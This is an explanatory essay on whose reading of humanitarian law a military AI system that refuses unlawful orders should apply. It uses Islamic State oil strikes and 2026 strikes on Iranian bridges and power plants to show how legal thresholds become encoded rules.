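# Whose reading of humanitarian law a military AI system should apply

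## How humanitarian law becomes rules for a machine

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Militaries usually call it the law of armed conflict or the law of war. Its targeting rules cover whom and what a force may attack, and how much harm to civilians it may cause in doing so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation, promotes and interprets this law. The ICRC, governments, allied armies and military lawyers share most of the wording but disagree, sometimes sharply, over what it covers.

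Artificial intelligence gives these old differences practical consequences. Engineers could design a refusing system, meaning a military AI system that declines, blocks or withholds help with an order that its rules classify as unlawful. Where two authorities interpret the same rule differently, the people who build or command the system must choose one interpretation, or reading, before it can classify orders under that rule. As far as the public record shows, no country has fielded a weapon that refuses orders on legal grounds. But armed forces already use software that proposes targets, and weapons that fire without a further human decision, and somebody's reading of the law shapes both.

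Governments have written many principles for military AI, but these don't settle whose reading of the law a system should apply. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of principles from national ministries, NATO and wider groups of states, and found that every multinational set requires lawfulness. Liivoja also attributes the principles partly to uncertainty about how to interpret existing law. This is slightly circular, because states unsure how to read the law adopted principles requiring their engineers to follow it.

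### Treaty, custom and the missing judge

Humanitarian law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary law, which is unwritten and arises from general practice that states accept as law. The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. It came into force on 7 December 1978 and had 175 parties by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. The Protocol therefore did not bind the United States or Iran as a treaty when the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

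Custom fills part of the gap, since some of the Protocol's provisions also count as customary law. But a state outside the treaty can accept a rule as custom and still dispute how the treaty's parties read it. The United States objected to ratifying mainly because the Protocol treats wars of national liberation as international conflicts, not because of how it defines a target. American military lawyers still have to know the text, and Air University Press, a US Air Force publisher, issued a guide to it, Richard's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (2019). The Protocol does not apply in most wars against armed groups, so states argue about targeting in those wars largely from custom.

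No standing court can settle most targeting disputes before the strike, so in practice the attacking force's own reading of the law is the one that counts. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments usually take years. The International Criminal Court tries individuals after the event, and the United States and Israel, among others, have not joined it. National courts rarely examine a planned attack. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law is poorly suited even to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack has killed civilians.

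### The tests and their open words

The ICRC's online casebook sets out four tests for a lawful attack, in order. The weapon and the tactic must be lawful in themselves, the target must be one a force may attack, the incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the attacker must take feasible precautions. Most disputes over targeting concern the last three.

The rule of distinction separates lawful targets from everything else. For objects, Article 52 of the Protocol limits attacks to military objectives, and an object qualifies only if it passes both halves of a test. By its nature, location, purpose or use it must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The article gives no measure of "effective". An ammunition store contributes effectively, but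 states disagree about how far back along the chain of supply, money and morale the contribution may run. "Definite" excludes a merely speculative gain, but the article sets no required degree of certainty.

Civilians have protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who fires a rifle at soldiers takes a direct part. Whether a driver who brings ammunition, a recruiter or someone who repairs vehicles does so depends on what "direct" means and on when participation begins and ends. Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and a building normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, counts as not contributing to military action. The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is enough for these rules to apply.

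Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A lawyer judges the attack by what the commander expected and had reason to expect, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach.

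Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to limit civilian harm. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. That leaves room to argue about how much time, surveillance and staff a force should have set aside for checking.

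A commander can apply words like these case by case. A conventional program cannot use them until someone replaces each one with a category, a number or a set of examples. A large language model can take the words themselves as input, but the interpretation then happens inside the model.

### From Article 52 to a line of code

Suppose everyone agrees that a television mast carries the enemy government's broadcasts and no military traffic. The broadcasts keep up the public's will to fight, and the question is whether that counts as an effective contribution to military action.

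A state first gives its official answer in a military manual, where the defence ministry explains to its forces how it understands the law. Two states' manuals could cite the same sentence of Article 52 but define "military action" differently. One might limit the term to the fighting and whatever contributes directly to it, which would make the mast a civilian object. The other might also include public support for the war.

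At the next stage, a legal adviser advises the commander, who makes the decision. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders, and an adviser will normally work from the manual of their own state.

Rules of engagement then turn law into orders about when and how a military may use force. The Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024) describes them as translating complex laws and policies into simpler instructions. A government whose manual permits an attack on the mast may still put broadcasting sites off limits as a matter of policy, because it wants the transmitters intact after the war or because an ally objects. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law, but they may not permit what the law forbids. Engineers who build a system from the rules of engagement alone will therefore encode a mixture of law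 and policy. When the system blocks an attack on the mast, the block itself won't show whether the reason was a reading of Article 52 or a wish to spare the transmitters.

Several lawyers regard rules of engagement as the natural instrument for regulating military AI. Vestner, in *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that existing international law gives no specific guidance on it. Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks the classic form is adequate but may eventually need customising, with rules written for a particular weapon instead of its operator. A weapon-specific rule would resemble a software setting much more than the rules soldiers now carry on cards do. Such rules might differ between states. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance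 of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, note that states' internal controls on military technology vary in strength and sophistication, and that states harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage, for instance within an alliance.

Target approval is ordinarily the last human stage. Analysts nominate a target, staff estimate the civilian harm, a lawyer comments, and an officer with the necessary authority approves or declines it. Blanchard and Bruun point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that AI can require people to settle general target types during design and development, long before anyone has a particular target in view. The legal and policy limits they set at that stage are the system's encoded rules. These rules can take the form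 of logic, lists, thresholds, training or filters, and a reading of humanitarian law can enter through any of the five.

| Place in the system | What somebody has to set | Wording that the setting interprets |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | The kinds of object that the system may propose or attack | "effective contribution", "definite" |
| Confidence threshold | How sure the system must be before it treats a person or object as a target | The rule on doubt; "feasible" verification |
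| Casualty threshold | The number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or policy bars it | "excessive", often with policy mixed in |
| Training example | Which past images or records carry the label "fighter" or "command post" | "direct part", "effective contribution" |
| Filter | Which sites, requests or answers the system holds back | Any of the above |

These places differ in how easily an outsider can find the reading. A lawyer can go through a list of target categories, see "broadcasting mast" on it and object. The same judgement is much harder to spot when it is spread over ten thousand labelled images, and the person who applied the labels may never have thought of it as a legal judgement. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, sketches a hypothetical targeting system that would combine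 parts learned from data with parts built on written knowledge. Such a design could keep the legal rules where a lawyer can inspect them. The learned parts would presumably still determine what the rules apply to, since a rule about fighters applies to a man only after something has classified him as one.

Where a rule is stored also affects who can change it. A headquarters might remove masts from a list in minutes, but it may need the developer, new data and another round of testing to remove a reading of the law from a trained model. The change authority is the person or body entitled to alter encoded rules, together with the procedure for doing so. An officer may hold this authority on paper but have no technical means of using it.

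### Wrong facts, wrong application, different rules

A strike can go wrong even when nobody disputes the law, for example because a map shows a mast where a clinic now stands. On 28 February 2026, US missiles killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note had not reached the main targeting database, according to officials' accounts of the Pentagon's investigation in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. No rival reading of Article 52 makes a working school a target, so the error was one of fact. The strike may also have broken the law. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding.

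People can also have the right facts and an agreed rule and still misapply the rule. For example, a staff whose manual protects the mast might approve a strike on it because someone under pressure ticked the wrong box or never opened the manual. The remedies are training, supervision and discipline. A system that can refuse such a strike might also help, since it would apply the agreed rule the same way at any hour.

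The question of whose reading a machine should apply arises when forces disagree about the rule itself. Two forces can have the same accurate information about a mast and follow their own manuals faithfully, yet only one attacks it. Better sensors or training would not narrow this disagreement. It can usually be distinguished from a factual error, although a factual error can lead to a legal dispute over how much checking was "feasible".

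### Software that advises and weapons that fire

The meaning of refusal depends on the type of machine. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision support systems, which give people information for a targeting decision, from autonomous weapons, which once activated identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A false identification by a decision support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, while one by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack.

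An advisory system could refuse by leaving the mast off its list of proposed targets, by declining to draft the strike plan, or by locking the file so that the request cannot go forward. Staff can work around the first two by adding the mast by hand. The lock stops the request only in that channel, and a commander with aircraft could still order the strike by telephone. An omission can be the most effective refusal, because busy staff may never consider an object that the software has not shown them. A warning is much weaker. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that before the Minab strike the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts calling for old information to be verified again, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside.

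Blanchard and Bruun explain that users of an autonomous weapon make the legal assessment before they activate it, and that designers can limit the weapon in advance by target type, area and length of operation. Refusal then means holding fire when the sensors detect an object outside those limits. Nobody may be able to overrule the weapon at that moment, which is useful if the order was unlawful but dangerous if it was lawful and the weapon was defending a town. Whether a machine acts autonomously can depend on its mode. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself. Weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons, clearly cover autonomous weapons, but states have yet to settle how far they cover advisory software.

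Many authorities could claim to supply the reading of the law for either kind of machine. The government whose forces use the machine answers to other states for what those forces do, the commander may face prosecution, and an operation may need allies' bases and intelligence. Other candidates are the commander's legal adviser, legislatures, courts, the ICRC, the company that writes the software, and the state that exports it. The machine could also supply its own reading, if its makers let it interpret the law.

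Investigators can examine a dispute between them by asking whose reading prevailed, who could have changed it and by what procedure, and what a system bound to each rival reading would have done. They can answer the first two questions, at least in part, from records and testimony. They have to infer the answer to the third from the rule and the facts of the strike, because no weapon that refuses to strike is known to be in use.

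## Islamic State's oil trucks: attacking what pays for a war

In September 2014 a coalition led by the United States began bombing the oil installations of Islamic State, the armed group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. The coalition intensified these attacks in October 2015 with a campaign the Americans named Operation Tidal Wave II. According to New York University's law school, oil was a key source of the group's revenue and paid for fighters and supplies. Adam Szubin, a senior US Treasury official, said in December 2015 that the group had made more than $500 million from oil on the black market. This figure could only be an estimate, since the group sold its crude through smugglers and middlemen.

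Aircraft hit wells, pumping stations, tanker trucks and stores of cash. In one attack near the Syrian town of Abu Kamal in November 2015, they destroyed 116 trucks by the Pentagon's count. O'Connor (2016), then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained in her speech *Applying the Law of Targeting to the Modern Battlefield* that, where feasible, US forces first dropped leaflets warning the drivers to get away from their vehicles. The law requires warnings only for attacks that may affect civilians, so the leaflets are good evidence that the Pentagon regarded the trucks as targets and the drivers as civilians.

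The coalition also targeted Islamic State's cash, and in January 2016 it bombed a former bank in Mosul where the group kept money. O'Connor recounted that the officer in charge had intelligence that the cash paid fighters and funded operations, and concluded that the cash itself was a military objective. Civilians were often nearby, so the officer timed the attack for when it seemed likely to harm the fewest. O'Connor then pointed to news reports from later that month that the group was halving its fighters' pay. Miller and Corey (2017), in *Follow the Money*, quote the defence secretary, Ashton Carter, as saying in April 2016 that the attacks were "putting a stranglehold" on the group's ability to pay its fighters. A pay cut reported within weeks of one strike is weak evidence of that strike's effect, though it fits with months of attacks on the group's income.

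Even when lawyers agree on what a truck was carrying and who would get the money, they disagree about whether an object that only earns money makes the "effective contribution to military action" that Article 52 requires.

### Three distances from the fighting

Two specialists in the law of war set out the usual categories in Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, an analysis of a later Justice Department opinion. War-fighting objects, such as a barracks or a depot holding fuel for tanks, have an immediate link to the enemy's military action. War-supporting objects have a less direct link, and the standard example is a factory that makes weapons or military equipment. Everyone accepts that objects of both kinds can be military objectives if attacking them offers a definite military advantage.

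War-sustaining objects contribute to a war mostly by bringing in revenue, part of which the enemy spends on its forces. The United States devised this category and counts some of these objects as military objectives. A tanker taking diesel to a column of armoured vehicles is a war-fighting object under any reading of the law, but if it is taking crude to a smuggler, it is at most a war-sustaining one.

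The American position is much older than Islamic State. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives the example of Union forces destroying Confederate cotton in the American Civil War so that the Confederacy could not use it to fund its operations. Its other example is the destruction of narcotics in Afghanistan to cut the income of the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The cotton example shows that armies have long attacked an enemy's income, but it is poor evidence of what Article 52 means because it predates the article by more than a century.

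An Air Force pamphlet of 1980 and a naval one of 1987 are better evidence of how the United States reads the present test, because both came out after the Protocol had given the test its wording. Both treated certain war-sustaining objects as military objectives. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual repeats Article 52's definition word for word and puts the wider American view in its explanation. Under section 5.6.6.2, an object need not provide "immediate tactical or operational gains" or contribute to a specific military operation. Section 5.17.2.3 covers the seizure or destruction of property to reduce the enemy's ability to "conduct or sustain operations", and mentions "war-sustaining infrastructure" by name. Egan (2016), speaking as the State Department's legal adviser, likewise interpreted the definition to include objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's "war-fighting or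 war-sustaining capabilities".

The Pentagon has since changed other parts of the manual. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* names two sections in the July 2023 revision, the manual's third. They cover how attackers assess information and verify targets. The revision introduced a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A planner who doesn't know where a refinery's money goes would now have to presume that the refinery is civilian. But if the planner knows that the money pays for the enemy's army, the presumption doesn't help decide whether this makes the refinery a target. The two war-sustaining passages were still in place when the Maduro analysis quoted them.

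So the American strikes followed the Pentagon's own reading, which only a few people could have changed. The general counsel's office compiled the manual. Under the U.S. Army's handbook on land warfare, soldiers and marines must follow the manual wherever the two conflict, so a military lawyer who finds the war-sustaining argument unconvincing still has to work from the manual. Allies have no formal say in the text, but outsiders can press for changes. O'Connor said discussions with journalists had improved the manual's first revision, which dealt with the position of journalists in war.

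### The limits its defenders accept

O'Connor said the Pentagon judged case by case whether an object that earned money for an enemy was a target, and she offered several reasons why such an object might fall outside the definition.

The most general reason is that each additional link in the causal chain between an object and military action usually makes the advantage from destroying the object less certain, she argued, and therefore less likely to count as "definite". Oil that Islamic State itself sold had a short chain, because the group channelled the proceeds directly to its fighting forces. The chain was longer for a grocer in Mosul who paid the group a tax, because the grocer had to make a profit, the group had to collect a share of it, and its treasurers had to choose to spend that share on weapons rather than on bread or street cleaning.

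O'Connor also asked who controlled the object. A family selling oil on its own account would not generally qualify as a military objective, nor would an ordinary bank run by civilians, even though both handle the same commodities as the sites the coalition bombed.

Islamic State also could not easily find another source of income as large as oil, and it could not print legitimate currency to replace burned banknotes. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, argues that if the enemy can readily get the money elsewhere, the gain from destroying one source is speculative. He calls this limit the "substitution effect" and concludes that an object which earns revenue qualifies only if it is a "regular, indispensable, and principal source for directly maintaining military action". Goodman had worked for O'Connor as special counsel at the Pentagon, so the similarity of their tests does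 not independently confirm either one.

These limits would protect a great deal if governments kept to them, but O'Connor announced hers in a speech and Goodman's come from scholarship, so neither set binds the next general counsel. After a strike on a prison in the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen, Lawfare's *The Al-Mayadeen Prison Bombing and the Problem of War-Sustaining Targets* suggested, from circumstantial evidence, that the United States might be extending the argument beyond the oil and cash targeted under President Obama. Nobody outside the targeting staff could tell whether it had, because the Pentagon does not normally publish the legal basis for each strike.

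### The case against

Groups of experts have rejected the war-sustaining category almost every time they have considered it. Just Security lists rejections in the San Remo Manual on naval warfare, a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, both editions of the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the Woomera Manual on military activity in space. The two Tallinn groups rejected it only by majority. A study group of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, considered exports that finance a war and found the connection to military action "too remote". It reasoned that an enemy might see "almost every civilian activity" as indirect support for the war, and that attacking on this basis would violate the principle of distinction.

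Individual critics have made much the same point. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, thought the idea "goes too far". Ken Watkin, a retired Canadian brigadier-general, placed it at the edge of a "very slippery slope".

Specialists strongly agree on this, but they don't make international law. Some of them also worked on several of the manuals, so the manuals are not wholly independent of one another. The most telling statement is probably the one in the Newport Manual, because a centre at the US Naval War College published it. The manual says that most states do not share the American reading that a war-sustaining contribution falls within the definition of a military objective.

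Any one ally's position is harder to establish, because official guidance can repeat the agreed words without addressing the dispute. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, part of a handbook for its armed forces, defines a civilian object as "any object that is not a military objective" and forbids attacks on it. A Canadian and an American officer could both accept this rule and still disagree about whether each truck in a convoy is a civilian object.

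Other states' strikes are ambiguous as well. O'Connor noted that Britain, France and Russia had also struck sites of this kind in Syria, particularly petroleum installations, to deny resources to Islamic State. She presumably meant this to show that the practice had wider support. But Islamic State's vehicles ran on fuel, and a government that rejects the war-sustaining category could have bombed the same installation to cut off the group's diesel. The strikes would show acceptance of the American reading only if those governments had said that they were attacking the revenue.

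### Does money contribute to military action?

The text gives the American reading some support. Article 52 requires an object to make an "effective" contribution, whereas civilians lose protection only when they take a "direct" part in hostilities. An object might help an army effectively even if it does so indirectly. It would also be odd if a force could destroy a crate of rifles but not the banknotes the enemy had set aside to buy it the next morning.

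Unlike a shell factory's output, money has no fixed use. Oil income can buy rifles, pay nurses or service a debt, and the enemy can move it from one purpose to another after an attack. The International Law Association's group was right that if income counts merely because it could buy rifles, every profitable business makes a contribution and the word "military" in Article 52 excludes very little.

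O'Connor and Goodman use the same fact to avoid most of this. If money is easy to move, it is often easy to replace, and destroying a replaceable source of income offers no definite advantage. Their limits protect most of an ordinary economy, but the protection is awkwardly uneven. A country with many industries can replace the income from any one of them, so each of its factories is safe from attack on this ground. The most exposed industry is one that a country lives off and cannot replace, which pays for its army and very likely for its hospitals too.

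The tests also fit an armed group better than a state. A state usually pays its export earnings into a general budget, which adds a link to O'Connor's chain and makes it harder to say that any one source "directly" funds the army. Neither she nor Goodman said how many links it takes before an object counts as civilian.

### One refinery, two rules

Suppose an enemy state owns a refinery that produces 100,000 barrels of fuel a day. It sells 80% abroad and delivers 20% to the army. The army needs 50,000 barrels a day, so the refinery supplies 40% of the army's fuel. The export income goes straight to the defence ministry and covers 60% of military spending, and the state has no other ready source of money.

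A programmer coding each reading into a system that refuses unlawful attacks would need thresholds that the law doesn't set. The thresholds below are invented for this example.

The narrow rule, for states that reject the war-sustaining category:

- If the plant supplies at least a quarter of the army's fuel, and the army cannot soon replace that fuel, then treat the plant as a military objective.
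- Otherwise treat it as a civilian object and refuse the strike. Ignore the export income.

The American rule, with the limits that O'Connor and Goodman accept:

- If the plant meets the narrow rule, then treat it as a military objective.
- If it does not, but the enemy's forces control its export income, and that income covers more than half of military spending, and they cannot soon replace it, then treat the plant as a military objective.
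- Otherwise treat it as a civilian object and refuse the strike.

| Sold abroad / to the army | Share of the army's fuel | Share of military spending that exports cover | Narrow rule | American rule with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 40% | 60%, hard to replace | Military objective | Military objective |
| 90% / 10% | 20% | about 68%, hard to replace | Refuse | Military objective |
| 100% / 0% | None | 75%, hard to replace | Refuse | Military objective |
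| 100% / 0% | None | 75%, but loans could replace it | Refuse | Refuse |

In the original case, both systems classify the refinery as a military objective, so the argument about money makes no difference there. The systems disagree once deliveries to the army fall below 12.5% of output, because the plant then supplies less than a quarter of the army's fuel. That figure depends entirely on the invented threshold. If the programmer set the threshold at a tenth of the army's fuel instead of a quarter, the two systems would agree until deliveries fell below 5% of output. The choice of threshold, which looks like a technical detail, would then have decided the refinery's status in the second row of the table.

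The shares of output can also be misleading. A small refinery producing 1,000 barrels a day could have the same split between exports and the army, with 20% going to the army, but meet only 0.4% of the army's needs. Under the narrow rule, the system would refuse to strike it.

The last row matters most to the critics' argument. If the programmer deleted the limits and kept only the idea that income sustains the war, the system would also approve the refinery in that row as a target, along with almost any other exporter that pays tax. O'Connor expressly rejected that version, but it differs from hers only by a few deleted conditions. A user who saw only the system's verdicts might not notice the change until it approved a target that the old rule would have blocked.

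Even when the two systems classify a target the same way, they can reach different conclusions about the attack. Suppose staff expect a strike on the original refinery to kill 30 civilians. Someone must then judge whether those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On the American reading, a planner may try to count the lost income as well as the lost fuel towards that advantage, while the narrow reading counts only the fuel. The narrow system might therefore reject a strike that the American one allows.

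A system applying the narrow reading would have blocked an attack on an Islamic State convoy carrying crude to a black-market buyer, unless it had information that the oil was going to the group's own forces. A system applying O'Connor's version would probably have accepted the trucks as targets and counted the drivers as civilians in its estimate of harm. If its designers had included the duty to warn, it might also have delayed the strike until someone confirmed that the leaflets had been dropped. Neither system could have decided from video alone, because video of a tanker doesn't show who is buying the oil.

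The American rule also depends on facts that change. O'Connor said that intelligence staff kept assessing whether the strikes were reducing the group's ability to pay fighters and buy weapons. If Islamic State had found another large source of income, the trucks might no longer have met her test. If an engineer had simply added "Islamic State oil tanker" to a list of permitted targets, the trucks would have stayed on the list even after they stopped meeting the test. Encoding the test itself would avoid this, but the system would need up-to-date financial intelligence about the enemy, and someone with the change authority would have to decide when that intelligence was too old to justify a strike.

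## Power stations and bridges in Iran: objects with two uses

A power station can supply both an air-defence radar and a maternity ward, and army lorries share bridges with school buses. Objects like these help an enemy's forces physically, not just by earning money, so even a state that rejects the war-sustaining category may attack some of them. Officials call them dual-use objects. Mark Lattimer, the director of a civilian rights organisation, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that the law has no such category and treats an object as either a military objective or a civilian object.

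Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write in the Yale Law Journal that most histories of dual-use targeting start in 1991, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity supply and bridges. The United States attacked similar targets in the Kosovo conflict and again in Iraq in 2003. Debate about attacking such targets resumed in 2026 over Iran.

### What Trump threatened and what the forces hit

After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which in peacetime carried about a fifth of the world's oil. President Trump made many of his threats to get the strait reopened. On 21 March he gave Iran 48 hours before the United States would "obliterate" its power plants, starting with the biggest, according to a Good Morning America timeline. WYSU's *Trump holds a press conference after profanity-laced post on Iran* (2026) reported that in early April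 he promised a "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day". Later that month he threatened "every single Power Plant, and every single Bridge" unless Iran accepted a deal. The United States has not destroyed them on that scale.

On 2 April US forces struck the new B1 bridge between Tehran and Karaj, which had not yet opened to traffic, according to Emirates 24/7's *US President Trump vows to hit more Iranian infrastructure*. i24NEWS's *Trump* reports that officials justified the strike by saying Iran could use the bridge to transport missiles and drones, and that Iranian state media reported at least 13 deaths. Israel struck eight bridge segments on 7 April, hours before one of Trump's deadlines. Its military said Iran used them for "transporting weapons & military equipment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel blows up Iranian bridges ahead of Trump deadline to save infrastructure* (2026).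 Israel also hit the South Pars gas field. Grif of the advocacy group CIVIC notes that the field provides most of Iran's domestic gas supply.

The two governments signed an interim agreement on 17 June, but it collapsed within weeks. In July American forces attacked bridges and railways in southern Iran. A senior US official said the aim was to disrupt supply routes to Bandar Abbas, a port with a naval headquarters, according to *Iran Update Special Report, July 17, 2026* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, called such targets "military logistics infrastructure", as Uniyal (2026) reported in *U.S. Targets Iranian Regime's Logistical Network, Striking Bridges and Airport*.

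The reports about water are harder to assess. *Dehumanized*, an American news report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, cites a conflict monitor that counted 21 strikes that hit or damaged civilian infrastructure between 9 and 18 July, including three at water sites. Iranian state media said that 10,000 people had lost drinking water. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told senators he knew of no reports of attacks on desalination plants, and another official said US forces hit only sites with "military capabilities". The monitor relied partly on state-linked media, and its count doesn't show what the attackers were aiming at.

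Iran attacked a power and desalination plant in Kuwait on 18 July. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) calls the attack a likely response to an alleged American strike on an Iranian desalination plant the day before. Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination.

On 22 July Trump threatened to destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship in the strait. American attacks had shrunk by November, when WSVN's *US strikes Iranian targets in the Strait of Hormuz, official says* described a limited operation, the first known since early September. But the threats continued, and on 2 December Iran's chief of staff said Iran would leave no infrastructure in the region if its enemies hit its power plants, gas plants or refineries, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

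### The ambassador's defence and the replies

Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, gave the most detailed legal defence of the April threats, in three television interviews. He said that infrastructure with a history of military use was a legitimate target, and that Iran had mixed military equipment with civilian sites. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* agreed that military use can turn a bridge into a military objective, but rejected treating all bridges as targets on that basis, because each target has to qualify separately.

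Former military lawyers said much the same. Rachel VanLandingham, a retired lieutenant colonel, argued in PBS's *What international law says about Trump's threats to bomb Iran's bridges* that every bridge and power plant needs its own analysis, and that a lawful target must contribute to military action, not merely to "the regime in general". Geoffrey Corn, a former army lawyer, said an order to attack infrastructure indiscriminately would be illegal and would put commanders in an "untenable position", according to CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law.

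UN officials used broader language. *The Destruction of Iran's Civilian Infrastructure*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, quotes the secretary-general's spokesperson calling attacks on civilian infrastructure "unacceptable" and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, saying that attacks on civilian objects amount to war crimes. Türk applied a similar standard to Iran's strikes on its neighbours. These statements don't settle whether a particular bridge had become a military objective. The UN-backed mission's war-crime findings don't settle it either. They concerned the Minab school and a sports centre, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

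A system built on the Pentagon's manual would therefore reject an order to hit every bridge in Iran, provided it checked each bridge individually. Orders to hit a single target are harder to judge, because they raise four questions on which the manual's critics and defenders still disagree.

### Where the military objective begins and ends

The threshold for military use is low. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, an object need only be useful to the armed forces. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, writes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that the amount of civilian use doesn't matter at this stage. A power plant that supplies a command post contributes effectively to military action even if nearly all its output goes to homes. Destroying it must still offer a definite military advantage.

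Lawyers disagree more about how much of a site counts as the object. The Pentagon's manual says "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". In 2021 Israel destroyed the Jalaa building, which housed media offices in Gaza, and then argued that Hamas's use of part of the building made the whole structure a military objective. Schmitt calls this the majority approach to a single structure, but he takes the minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the part in military use, the rest remains civilian. Both approaches treat each structure separately, so military fuel in one tank doesn't make the neighbouring tanks targets.

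Before a machine can apply such a rule, each object needs a boundary. Suppose a target database stores each object as an outline on a map. An analyst who draws one outline around a power plant, instead of one around each building, has already answered part of the legal question by treating the plant as a single object.

The definition also covers an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use. The B1 bridge had not opened, so the officials' claim that it could carry missiles seems to rely on purpose. Lattimer notes that the Pentagon's manual includes "intended or possible use in the future". Schmitt would require evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily. A system that treated "possible" use as sufficient would accept the B1 bridge, and almost any other road bridge in Iran, as a target. A system built on Schmitt's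 test would refuse unless its users supplied evidence of Iran's intentions. The officials may have had such evidence, but the only reason they gave was that the bridge could carry missiles.

Ukraine's July strikes on two of the online retailer Wildberries' warehouses in Russia killed eight employees. Ukraine defended the strikes by citing the warehouses' present use, which President Zelensky said was to supply components for drone production. Schmitt explains that the warehouses would be military objectives if they regularly passed parts to the armed forces, but not if they merely stocked electronics that a drone maker might one day buy. Two AI systems with the same legal rules could still reach different conclusions about the strikes if only one accepted Zelensky's claim as sufficient evidence.

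### Whether the lost civilian use counts

Israel argued that once the whole Jalaa building had become a military objective, damage to its civilian offices no longer belonged in the proportionality analysis. Lattimer reports that some other militaries take the same approach but the ICRC does not. The American manual gives the approach some support, since it says that a military objective "is not a civilian object". Proportionality covers damage to civilian objects, so on a strict reading damage to the building does not count.

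The argument produces odd results. If a building had one military office on the top floor, the estimate of harm could leave out the eleven floors of civilian offices below it. For a bridge, the estimate would leave out the loss of the crossing, however many villages depended on it. It would still count civilians on the bridge, because they keep their protection wherever they are.

Under the ICRC's approach, the loss of the object's civilian part counts against the attack. A programmer would then have to decide how to compare the loss of an office or river crossing with a military advantage. A reading that excludes this loss makes the software simpler, so a developer might be tempted to choose it for reasons unrelated to law.

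Even lawyers who weigh the loss of an object's civilian use don't count every hardship. According to Just Security's April analysis, the Pentagon's manual excludes "mere inconvenience or temporary disruptions to civilian life". An evening without television is clearly an inconvenience of this kind, but an outage that stops a ventilator or a water pump is different because it can kill people.

### Deaths after the lights go out

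In 1991, the coalition's bombing of Iraq cut the electricity that the country needed to pump clean water and treat sewage, and disease spread afterwards. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) used a household survey to compare deaths before and after the war began. It found that mortality among children under five had roughly tripled, and estimated more than 46,900 excess child deaths between January and August 1991.

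That figure combines the effects of the attacks on the grid with those of trade sanctions, other war damage and the uprisings that followed the war, and the survey could not separate them. The rise was smallest in Baghdad and largest in the north and south, where the uprisings took place. The study is good evidence that a war can kill many children after the bombing ends, but weak evidence of how many deaths to expect from one damaged power station.

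Schmitt argues that attackers must count civilian death, injury and illness that they can reasonably foresee, including harm from lost hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment. He considers it beyond dispute that this duty extends past the immediate effects of the blast, but concedes that its outer limits are unclear. The April analysis in Just Security, which relies heavily on the Pentagon's manual, also counts foreseeable indirect effects and excludes speculative ones. A planner who knows that a hospital has six hours of generator fuel can foresee patients dying on the first day. Illness from dirty water two months later is much harder to foresee, because engineers might repair the grid or aid agencies might deliver clean water.

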